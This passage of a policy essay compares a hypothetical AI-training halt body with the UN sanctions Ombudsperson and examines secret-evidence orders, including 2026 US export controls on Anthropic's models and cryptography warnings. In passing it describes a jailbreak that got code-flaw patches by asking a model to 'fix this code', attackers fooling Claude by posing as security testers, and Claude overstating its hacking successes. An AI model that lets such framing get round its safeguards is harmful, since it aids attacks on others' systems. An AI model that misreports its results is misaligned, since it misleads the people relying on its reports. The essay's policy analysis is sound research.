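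In *Between Law and the Exception* (2013), Gavin Sullivan and Marieke de Goede worried that the office could do harm when it worked well, by making the use of intelligence respectable. They saw it as a hybrid of law and security practice. On this view, a standard such as "reasonable and credible" lets secret reports count as evidence, and careful review makes it easier for governments to keep punishing people based on them.

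Sullivan and de Goede's criticism matters for an AI training halt because a reviewer could win acceptance for a body that does not deserve it. Whether the reviewer's approval means anything depends on how often the reviewer withholds it. The Ombudsperson has withheld approval in more than two cases out of three, much more often than their argument might suggest.

### The defence

Prost defended the office as a fair process designed for a political body that would never have accepted a court. Petitioners learn at least the outline of the case against them and can answer it, and an independent reviewer then examines the evidence. Andrej Lang similarly argued in *Alternatives to Adjudication in International Law* (2023) that an office without a court's powers can still restrain governments in an area where they refuse to accept judges.

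This defence is persuasive if the alternative to the Ombudsperson is no review at all, but less persuasive if the alternative is a court. The EU's top court did not accept the office as a substitute for judicial review when it ruled for Kadi in 2013, even though the judges had seen the reverse-consensus rule in operation and the committee had delisted Kadi the year before on the Ombudsperson's recommendation.

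### Did acceptance rise?

Biersteker and van den Herik offer the best evidence that the Ombudsperson repaired the sanctions' legitimacy. They counted 50 court challenges to UN listings that ended between 2000 and 2023, and sorted them by sanctions list.

| Period in which the case ended | Al-Qaeda and Islamic State list | Other UN lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before the office began work in 2010 | 18 | 1 |
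| From 2010 onwards | 14 | 17 |
| Of these, since 2017 | 0 | 13 |

Lawsuits disappeared among people who could take their case to the Ombudsperson, an independent reviewer, but continued among people on the other sanctions lists, such as those for Libya, Iran and North Korea, who could not. Some courts have refused to hear a case until the listed person had gone to the Ombudsperson, which suggests that judges had come to trust the office.

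The number of listings does not explain this pattern. The other lists held 61 per cent of all names in 2025. If every listing had been equally likely to produce a lawsuit, the chance of all 13 recent cases coming from those lists would have been about 1 in 600.

Who is on the lists may explain more of it. The other lists include politicians, officials and their relatives, who are more likely than Islamic State fighters to have lawyers and European bank accounts. Aisha Qadhafi, the daughter of Libya's former ruler, persuaded an EU court in 2021 to annul the EU's travel restrictions on her. The figures are also based on when cases ended, so some of the 14 later al-Qaeda cases must have begun before there was an Ombudsperson.

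The office may also have ended lawsuits by helping people come off the list, since they then had no need to sue, whether or not they thought the procedure was fair. That would be an effect of outcome favourability, so the people whom the committee refused are a better test of procedural justice. The committee turned down 16 requests between February 2018 and March 2025, yet Biersteker and van den Herik found no legal challenges to the al-Qaeda list that were concluded between 2017 and 2023. Some of those refused may have accepted the result, but others may have been in prison, short of money or living in a country whose courts would not help.

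Any change among governments is harder to see. The EU never again had to choose between its courts and the Security Council over the al-Qaeda list, but the same few countries kept proposing most of the names, and the Ombudsperson still struggles to get answers from many states. The office seems to have done a good deal to satisfy courts but rather little to make governments enthusiastic. Biersteker and van den Herik are more optimistic about its effect on legitimacy, but the Swiss foreign ministry funded their research and contributed ideas, and Switzerland was one of the states campaigning for such reforms.

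Governments also still settle some cases without the Ombudsperson. On 24 October 2026 the committee removed three people at the request of the state that had listed them, according to a UN press release reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 26, 2026* (2026). All three had worked for al-Nusrah, a Syrian armed group that was no longer on the list. Delistings can therefore follow a political change without any independent finding about the evidence.

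### The 2024 reform

By 2022, most Council members at an informal meeting wanted to open the Ombudsperson's review to people on every UN list. The Council considered doing this for its new sanctions on Haiti, but in July 2024 it adopted Resolution 2744, a weaker reform that gave the Focal Point some of the Ombudsperson's work without the power that makes the Ombudsperson effective.

| | Focal Point, 2006 | Focal Point, 2024 | Ombudsperson |
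|---|---|---|---|
| Gathers evidence from states | No | Yes | Yes |
| Holds a dialogue with the petitioner | No | Yes | Yes |
| Writes a full report | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends a decision | No | No | Yes |
| Result if the committee is divided | Name stays | Name stays | Name comes off, unless a member refers the case to the Council |

The new Focal Point spends up to four months gathering information and two on dialogue, but it is not allowed to say whether a person should come off the sanctions list. Biersteker and van den Herik suggest that it arrange the facts so that readers can see which conclusion they support. They fear that this weaker procedure will come to seem normal because it covers 14 sets of sanctions and the Ombudsperson covers one. If the Council ended the al-Qaeda sanctions, the Ombudsperson's stronger procedure would end too.

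The reform suggests the Council understood that the Ombudsperson's power came from making recommendations that were awkward to reject. Its members were willing to let a second reviewer see evidence and hear petitioners, but not make such recommendations. Some members objected even to this limited role. When Biersteker and van den Herik finished their article, published in March 2026, the Secretary-General had still not appointed the new Focal Point, largely because the Council's permanent members disagreed.

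### What would carry over to a halt

Some of the Ombudsperson's methods would suit a body that halts AI training. The body could sign agreements with governments on access to classified evidence before any finding was disputed, because few governments would negotiate calmly during a dispute. It could send every halt for review automatically, since there would be few. Its reviewer could also ask whether the danger exists now rather than whether the body was right to act originally. If the developer had since added safeguards, the body could lift the halt without admitting a mistake.

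A slow review would not let dangerous training continue, because a halt could stay in force during the review, as sanctions do while the Ombudsperson works. The delay would harm the developer instead. If the halt applied to only one company's training run, a 14-month review could leave that company far behind its rivals even if it won its case.

A reviewer's speed would depend on why the evidence was secret. The Ombudsperson spends four to six months just collecting information from governments. If the finding rested on volunteers' conversations with a model, the halting body would already hold the transcripts, and a reviewer with the right training might need only weeks. If it rested on an informant's report, the reviewer would have to wait for an intelligence agency to cooperate, and it might refuse.

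The rule that withheld evidence does not count against the petitioner is more dangerous for a training halt than for sanctions. Someone wrongly taken off a sanctions list regains a bank account, but the committee can list them again. If a reviewer wrongly lets training resume because an agency would not reveal its source, someone might copy or steal the finished model before anyone could correct the mistake. A safer rule might keep the halt in force for a short fixed period without full evidence, then end it if the agency still refused to show the reviewer anything.

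The reverse-consensus rule would work differently when the parties are states. In a sanctions case, the petitioner has no vote and most committee members care little about the result. In a halt, the affected company's government might sit on the deciding body. Under reverse consensus, that government alone could prevent a unanimous rejection, so a recommendation to restart training would be almost impossible to stop. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, whose council at first consists only of the United States and China, either country could release its own company once the reviewer agreed, so both would fight hard over who became the reviewer. The permanent members' failure to agree on a Focal Point, who cannot make recommendations, suggests that agreeing on a reviewer would be difficult.

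A hearing also means less to a powerful state than to a listed person. A listed person cannot appear before the Security Council, so an interview with a senior judge is a great improvement. A state with a leading AI company has its own scientists and would probably want them to examine the evidence. It might accept a panel with members from several countries more readily than a single Ombudsperson, and the panel would need people who could repeat the tests.

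The Ombudsperson's success would carry over best in national courts. If a company challenged the law that enforced a halt, judges might be more willing to leave the secret evidence to an independent reviewer, as some courts have done with sanctions. But the Ombudsperson earned that trust by repeatedly recommending that people be removed from the sanctions list and seeing the committee comply. A halting body's reviewer might have only one case in the first few years, and no record. Reviewing smaller decisions first, such as refusals to approve the medium-sized training runs in Scher and colleagues' treaty, would give the reviewer a chance to disagree with the body in public before having to review a halt.

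## How do companies respond to security restrictions whose grounds they cannot see?

Governments would agree to a halt, but developers would have to carry it out, often knowing less about the evidence than their governments do. Companies already receive national security orders that come with little or no explanation. They can obey, do more than the order requires, sue, lobby, protest in public or move the work to another country. Many combine these responses, since a company that obeys an order can still sue over it later.

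### Doing more than the law requires

Banks often go further than sanctions require. A bank that moves money for someone under sanctions risks an enormous penalty, and in 2014 BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for breaking American sanctions. The bank has little reason to take that risk for a customer who sends small sums to Somalia, because it earns very little from the account. Since it cannot see the intelligence behind a listing, it also cannot work out whom officials will suspect next, so it may drop every customer who carries some risk. In 2013 Barclays decided to close the account of Dahabshiil, a large Somali money-transfer company, without accusing it of any crime. Dahabshiil won a temporary injunction from a London court and settled with the bank the next year. A 2017 study for the Charity & Security Network found that about two-thirds of American non-profits working abroad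 had trouble with their banks.

Secret listings only partly explain why banks turn away customers, since banks also fear vague public rules and dislike unprofitable customers. But a halt could have a similar effect. If developers did not know which test result had triggered it, cautious ones might cancel smaller training runs that the order allowed, including runs for safety research. A cloud company might refuse customers from whole countries. The body that ordered the halt would record excellent compliance, and nobody would count the lawful work that had stopped.

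### Going to court

American courts have given companies a right to see some of the evidence against them, but not the classified part. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four firms that planned wind farms in Oregon, some of them near airspace where the US Navy trained. In 2012 the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of officials who check foreign purchases for security risks, told Ralls to stop building, and President Obama then ordered it to sell the firms. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, CFIUS did not have to share any of its grounds at the time, classified or not, and usually shared none.

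In July 2014 an appeals court held that Ralls should have been allowed to see and answer the unclassified evidence, according to the summary in Justia's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments* (2014). The government then produced some documents but did not change its position on the sale, according to a legal update on Mondaq.

The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi did better, because the Pentagon turned out to have very little evidence. In January 2021 the Pentagon named Xiaomi a "Communist Chinese military company", which would have barred Americans from investing in it. When Xiaomi sued, the Pentagon gave the court a two-page document (Thompson Hine, 2021). The Pentagon relied on two facts: an award to Xiaomi's chief executive and the company's plans to invest in 5G and AI (Cato Institute). The judge suspended the designation that March (US District Court for the District of Columbia,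 *Memorandum Opinion*), and in May the Pentagon agreed to drop it.

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app's American business by 19 January 2025 or lose access to American app stores. TikTok sued, and objected when the government gave the appeals court classified evidence that the company could not see. The appeals court upheld the law in December 2024, and the Supreme Court did so unanimously in January 2025, both relying only on the public record. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed this because he thought secret evidence in court raised obvious constitutional problems.

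That public record contained no proof that China had misused TikTok in the United States, and the government conceded that it had no specific intelligence of China manipulating what Americans saw there. The judges accepted the government's prediction that China could do so, giving weight to the fact that Congress had made the judgement. In Kadi's case, EU judges also decided without the secret evidence, and they annulled his listing. A government that wants its order upheld therefore needs a public case strong enough to win without secret evidence. A halting body could try to build one from success rates and test methods, but it would be asking judges to accept a prediction that no elected legislature had made.

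### Lobbying, protest and moving away

TikTok had also tried to stop the law in Congress. In March 2024 it sent its American users a message urging them to call their representatives, and they flooded the offices with calls. That same day, the House committee handling the bill heard classified testimony and then approved the bill 50 to 0. The campaign had little chance of changing the lawmakers' minds because they had heard evidence that the callers had not.

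Software engineers have long protested publicly. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. The cryptographer Adam Back printed a few lines of encryption code on T-shirts, with a notice that the shirt was a munition, and encouraged people to wear them across the border. Companies also looked for ways around the rules. In 1999 the American firm RSA Data Security set up a business in Australia, where local programmers could write and sell encryption that RSA could not export from the United States. The United States relaxed most of the controls in 2000.

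Some organisations move abroad before anyone restricts them. The foundation that maintains RISC-V, a free chip design, moved from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 because its members worried about future trade restrictions. Training a large AI model is harder to move, since it needs tens of thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. But a developer can rent computing power abroad, so if a halt left out even one country with big data centres, developers could train their models there.

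### The order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government forced the AI developer Anthropic to withdraw its most powerful products and did not publish its grounds for doing so. Anthropic's Mythos 5 model was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the best human experts, and the company let only selected organisations use it, for defence. On 9 June it publicly released Fable 5, the same model with safeguards to block hacking. A week earlier President Trump had signed an executive order that invited developers to show the government new models before release and expressly ruled out compulsory licences.

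*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the shutdown to a telephone call about a "jailbreak", a way round Fable's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with White House officials on 11 June and then with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. That afternoon a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, required the company to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States. By 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone.

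American users lost access even though the letter did not cover them. Under the rules on "deemed exports", giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The order applied immediately, covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and threatened criminal penalties. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time. Like the banks, it stopped much lawful business because it had no other sure way to avoid breaking the law.

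### Three explanations

Lutnick did not publish the letter, but Reuters saw a copy three days later. He wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get to use the models, according to the Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Bloomberg then published the text. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found it odd that Lutnick had relied on a rule about particular countries to deny access to foreigners of every nationality. He also had not explained what foreign intelligence services could do with the models.

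In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that officials had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. The company had also read a report that it took to be the basis of the order. It said the technique had uncovered a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard across the industry would stop almost every new release. It did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to do so under a law with a transparent process.

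Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's unpublished report at Anthropic's request, described the technique in a blog post. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Fable refused when the researchers asked it to review code for security problems, but produced patches when they asked it to "fix this code". The patches showed where the flaws had been. Moussouris thought blocking such requests would mainly hurt people trying to defend their own software.

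Officials' third explanation was Anthropic's behaviour. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak gave users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's response had destroyed trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials complained that Anthropic had not honoured the executive order, and the White House brought up an earlier dispute over a foreign company with access to Mythos and alleged links to the Chinese Communist Party. People close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything and said it had cut off the foreign company when asked.

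These explanations could all be true, because a jailbreak that Anthropic was slow to fix might well help Chinese intelligence. But they call for different remedies. Anthropic could deal with foreign spies by checking who its customers were, and with the jailbreak by blocking one kind of request. If the problem was its attitude, neither would be enough. One person familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that a change of attitude might settle the matter. A developer halted on secret grounds would likewise have to guess what to change before training could resume.

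### Why outsiders suspected politics

The administration had been fighting Anthropic for months. Early in 2026 the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and named the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had never given an American business. Anthropic sued, and a judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California called the record the government had produced to justify those actions "slim" (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

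With that history and no published evidence, many people assumed the worst about the June order. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, encouraged them by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, in the AI newsletter Transformer, said it was hard to tell a safety measure from an attempt to crush a company the government disliked. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* said Commerce could end the speculation by publishing what the threat was, what Anthropic had to do about it and whether other models had the same weakness.

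There is also evidence of a real security concern. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable came out. Two weeks after the order, the administration asked OpenAI, whose chief executive was on much better terms with it, to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Hostility towards Anthropic may still have been a motive, but these facts make it unlikely to have been the only one.

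Publishing the evidence might not have helped. As details came out, security experts had more to object to. By 15 June about 100 had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order, arguing mainly that other models, including Chinese ones, could do what Amazon had seen Fable do. If Amazon's report was all the government had, full publication would probably have increased opposition by showing how weak the case was. Secrecy then did not reduce acceptance of the order, and may even have increased it. If the government had stronger evidence, secrecy kept it from making its best argument. Outsiders could not tell whether it did. Moussouris was working at Anthropic's request, and some signatories used its models.

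### How the order ended

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, and they met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity.

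Anthropic had also trained a new filter. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the filter blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It repeats that the danger had been slight, since every model Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the single working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic had therefore changed its product to satisfy an order that it still thought unnecessary.

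Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, objected that he had set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal, and that the exact commitments remained secret. The firm had an interest in the matter because it represented Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada that had sued to overturn the order and dropped the case once access returned.

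No court therefore decided whether the order in that case was lawful, and there was reason to doubt that it was. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009 to 2014, that the industry had relied on for the view that using software over the internet is not an export. A bill to extend the controls to remote access was still before Congress.

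In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler also denied that the decision was based on a telephone call and said it followed from the government's own risk assessment. When a member of Congress asked who had made that assessment, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. By then Anthropic had reported that researchers from the same body considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true if the testers thought the safeguards strong but the remaining risk too high, but the government has not published an assessment that would show whether they did.

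### What the secrecy cost

Anthropic complied fully within hours and kept the models offline for 18 days, while saying publicly that the order was a mistake. Secrecy did not prevent compliance, but it contributed to suspicion of the government's motives and uncertainty about what the government might do next.

*Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that House members of both parties wrote to Lutnick asking what analysis officials had done and whether other companies should expect the same. AI executives who had supported the administration for its promise to leave them alone began asking for formal rules, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). But one policy adviser described the companies as "walking on eggshells", because lobbying too hard might bring export controls on them too. If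 few companies complain after a secret order, the reason may therefore be fear rather than acceptance.

No law or order required OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners and waited until July for approval of a wider launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that the order against Anthropic had turned requests into commands. The government has since written, but not published, a framework for testing new models, and in December officials reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some research on cryptography.

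Other developers may not behave as Anthropic did. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that same month that the government should have the power to block dangerous models, so open defiance would have been awkward. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Officials could see within minutes whether Fable, a public service, was still running, but a training run inside a private data centre is much easier to hide. Anthropic could also hope to restore the service within weeks. A training halt might last for years, which would give developers more reason to sue or look for a way round it.

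### Fair procedure inside companies

Some of the best evidence that managers respond to fair procedure comes from inside multinational companies, where head office can give orders but often cannot watch how a subsidiary carries them out. W. Chan Kim and Renée Mauborgne, two management researchers at the business school INSEAD, surveyed the heads of subsidiaries for *Procedural Justice, Attitudes, and Subsidiary Top Management Compliance with Multinationals' Corporate Strategic Decisions* (1993). They asked about five features of the way head office made strategic decisions:

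1. Head office knew the subsidiary's local situation.
2. Both sides could speak during the process.
3. Subsidiaries could challenge head office's views.
4. Head office explained its final decisions.
5. It treated different subsidiaries consistently.

Managers who thought the process was fair were more committed to the company, trusted head office more and complied more fully with its decisions. In a 1996 article, *Procedural Justice and Managers' In-role and Extra-role Behavior*, Kim and Mauborgne found that managers who thought procedures were fair also tended to do more than their jobs required. In a halt, this extra cooperation may matter more than obedience alone, because an inspector can see that a training run has stopped but would need the developer's help to learn what the model could do or whether someone had copied it.

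The June order did badly on all five counts. Anthropic had 90 minutes to respond and no formal way to challenge the decision. It got little explanation and could see that its rivals' models were still available. It obeyed anyway, because the government could prosecute it. It also gave the help that Kim and Mauborgne would expect from managers who felt fairly treated, such as early access to future models and computing power for government tests. Some of this help continued work it was already doing, and some was a condition of getting its products back, so the help is weak evidence of how fair the company thought the process was.

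Secrecy would limit a halting body mainly on explanation and consistency. But a developer, unlike the head of a subsidiary, has no stake in the success of the body that gives the order. The surveys also cannot rule out that managers who already trusted head office were more inclined both to obey and to call the process fair.

### When the order is international and rivals may not obey

A halting body could not prosecute anyone and would have to ask governments to act, so a developer would probably start by lobbying its own government to refuse. Its strongest argument would be that foreign rivals will continue training. The security experts who wrote in June already warned that China's models were improving while the order kept Fable from American defenders. The US government could lift that order whenever it chose, but under a treaty it would have to either persuade the halting body to end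 a halt or violate the agreement.

Under the earlier rule, a self-interested developer stops if the expected penalty and the expected loss from a disaster (*pS* + *D*) together outweigh the gain from continuing (*B*). A rival that might disobey adds a further cost of stopping. Let *L* be what the developer loses by falling behind if it stops and the rival does not, and *q* the chance it gives to the rival stopping. It now stops only if

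*pS* + *D* > *B* + (1 − *q*)*L*.

Secrecy can lower *q* as well as *D*. A developer that has seen no evidence may assume that its rival has seen none either and will take the order no more seriously. If *L* is $20 billion and secrecy lowers *q* from 0.9 to 0.6 (invented figures), the expected cost of falling behind rises from $2 billion to $8 billion. Showing the evidence to each developer privately would not fully solve this, because none would know whether the others were convinced. A joint briefing for experts from all the leading developers would help more. Even then, a developer that thought its rival would cause the disaster anyway might give *D* less weight.

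Anthropic stopped in June even though its competitors were free to continue. It had little choice, because *p* was close to 1 and *S* included criminal penalties. A developer whose government enforces a halt would probably stop too, even if it thought the order unfair and its rivals continued. Enforcement is more likely to fail than compliance, because the government would have to punish its own leading company on evidence it might not have seen, while a rival government decided whether to do the same.

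## Why do scientists doubt danger claims when the evidence is withheld?

A government deciding whether to enforce a halt, or a company deciding whether to fight it, would ask its scientists whether the finding was credible. Scientists learn to distrust a result until someone else has repeated it. They cannot repeat a test whose method and data are secret, so they have to judge the claim by who is making it. They may doubt it because the claimant gains from being believed, or because they remember earlier warnings that did not come true.

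### What a bare claim is worth

Suppose a scientist thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous. If it is, the developer will announce this with probability *t*. If it is harmless, the developer might still raise the alarm with probability *f*, because it has made a mistake or wants attention. Once the developer has raised the alarm, the scientist should put the chance of danger at

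0.1*t* / (0.1*t* + 0.9*f*).

Let *t* be 0.9. If the developer rarely raises false alarms (*f* = 0.03), the chance of danger rises from 10 to 77 per cent. If it often does (*f* = 0.3), the chance rises only to 25 per cent. (All these figures are invented.)

False alarms are less likely when the evidence is published, because other scientists would expose them. When it is withheld, scientists have to judge the chance of a false alarm from the claimant's motives and record. An AI developer that calls its own model dangerous is also telling investors that the model is powerful, and may be encouraging regulation that smaller rivals cannot afford. Each alarm that looks premature makes people more likely to suspect that the next one is false.

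The body that ordered a halt would be claiming a danger that the developer would usually deny. That body has an interest in finding dangerous capabilities, because finding them justifies its budget. Scientists would have much more reason to believe a finding that the developer confirmed, because the developer would be speaking against its own interest.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a text for several paragraphs. It released only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to produce fake news, spam and abuse. Anima Anandkumar, then head of machine learning research at the chip company Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and hype while preventing others from reproducing its work. Critics also noticed that withholding the model had brought OpenAI a lot of publicity.

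OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, and gave outside researchers access in the meantime. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible the model's text was, and the full version scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already built and released a copy in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing. Their copy showed that OpenAI's results were real and that withholding the model could delay others by only a few months.

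The warning about GPT-2 was premature, though the general worry about misuse was better founded. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had shut down five covert influence campaigns that used its much stronger models, though none had gained a large audience by using them. Many researchers still remember GPT-2 as the model that was "too dangerous to release", and cite it when a developer withholds something. If a halting body's first finding came several years too early, it could expect researchers to cite that finding against it in the same way.

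### The espionage report of November 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at only a few points.

Security researchers objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses and file signatures that other defenders use to search their own systems for the same intruder. Companies that report a hacking campaign usually publish some. Without them, nobody else could look for the attackers or check that China was responsible. Dan Tentler, who runs a security firm, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told a US senator who was alarmed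 by the report that people seeking regulatory capture were manipulating him.

Some details of the report weaken the theory that Anthropic was advertising. Anthropic admitted that Claude had often exaggerated its successes, such as by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. The report also damaged Anthropic's reputation for safety, because it showed that the attackers had fooled Claude by pretending to be security testers. But the next day Anthropic had to correct its figure for the attack's speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in all, often several per second. Outsiders did not have the data to find such an error themselves.

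Later evidence supports the claim that AI can do much of an attacker's work. In February 2026, Amazon's security team reported that a modestly skilled attacker had used commercial AI tools to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, but British government testers also found rapid progress. None of this confirms who carried out the 2025 campaign or how much of it the AI did. Scientists may similarly come to accept that a kind of danger exists but still doubt the particular finding used to trigger a halt.

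### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. Cryptography is the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. The agencies were the National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, the cybersecurity agency CISA, and the White House cyber office. They did not name the companies or the algorithms. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but wanted industry to upgrade quickly.

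The same day, the NSA told operators of classified networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to withstand future quantum computers. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, quoted a passage that called the new threat, combined with existing worries about quantum computing, "a significant threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two messages, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both can be true, because a weakness may be serious in the long run without endangering most people today. But readers could not tell whether officials meant that, disagreed with each other, or were downplaying the danger.

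It was also unclear which discoveries officials meant. Two days earlier Anthropic had published papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards, and Otto linked the warning to them. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, were more cautious about the link, because officials had mentioned several companies and the NSA had not changed its advice on lattice standards. The laboratories did not confirm until 5 December that the secret weaknesses were unrelated to the papers.

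NIST, the agency in charge of civilian encryption standards, put out a short statement late on 3 December. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that it named no algorithm and seemed to address only the published papers. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, also collected what better-known experts were telling people:

| Expert | Apparent basis | Conclusion |
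|---|---|---|
| Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare | A briefing to the company | The matter is serious, and people should assume that the main methods behind web encryption are affected |
| Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library | Which algorithms the NSA's guidance singled out | One common family of algorithms is probably weaker than people thought |
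| Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and writer | A source he considers reliable | One official standard is "broken", though cryptographers define that word differently from most people |
| Rob Joyce, a former NSA official | Not given | People are reading too much into the advisories |

Soghoian understood that the experts briefed by officials had promised secrecy. If they spoke, they risked losing access to information about the most important event of their careers. Academic cryptographers were mostly silent too. The people who could have corrected wild guesses therefore had strong reasons not to, and the public couldn't tell which guesses came from inside knowledge.

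Valsorda's reasoning shows how hard it is to give useful instructions without revealing something about the evidence. The NSA had to tell operators which algorithms to replace, and an expert could infer something about the evidence from that list. If a halting body stopped only one kind of training, developers and would-be attackers could make similar inferences.

The secrecy caused panic as well as doubt. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, described online fears that banks and much of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that Bitcoin, which relies on cryptographic signatures to prove ownership, lost more than 20 per cent of its value. Shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply. By Saturday 5 December, a US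 official was assuring reporters that nobody needed to hoard food, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

Others suspected that the government had already known about the flaws. The NSA protects American communications but also exploits weaknesses in other people's, and Soghoian asked whether it had found these flaws years ago and kept them for its own use. There is no public evidence that it had. Only people with access to classified information could check, so a denial would not have reassured anyone who already distrusted the agency.

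### What the laboratories disclosed

In the joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that each had found flaws while testing unreleased models. They said the flaws lay in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They had reported the flaws to the government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027.

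They still named no algorithm, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Disclosing the methods would plainly be dangerous, but the danger in disclosing the dates is harder to see. The dates would also show how long the companies and the government had waited before warning anyone, so withholding them could look like the needless secrecy that Myrick's respondents minded most.

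*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NSA had briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and valid. His statement carries some weight because he has a professional reputation to lose. But the centre is part of GCHQ, the NSA's closest foreign partner, and Whitehouse did not explain how anyone had checked the mathematics. Sceptics who distrusted the NSA therefore had little reason to treat his statement as independent confirmation.

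### Did the laboratories pause?

Details of the pause emerged gradually. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, traced it to private conversations that began in the summer, when Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told officials about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked the companies to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work.

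On 30 November The Information reported that OpenAI had paused some of this research, and on 3 December The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused it at the NSA's request. In their joint statement the companies neither confirmed nor denied a pause, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. VandeHei thought it was unclear whether every laboratory had complied. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, two people familiar with the matter then told Reuters that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused. Google had stopped in November, and one of the two people said Anthropic had paused in October.

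The companies probably did pause, but the evidence comes from unnamed sources. Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters, and OpenAI referred the agency to the joint statement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work is done and who sees it.

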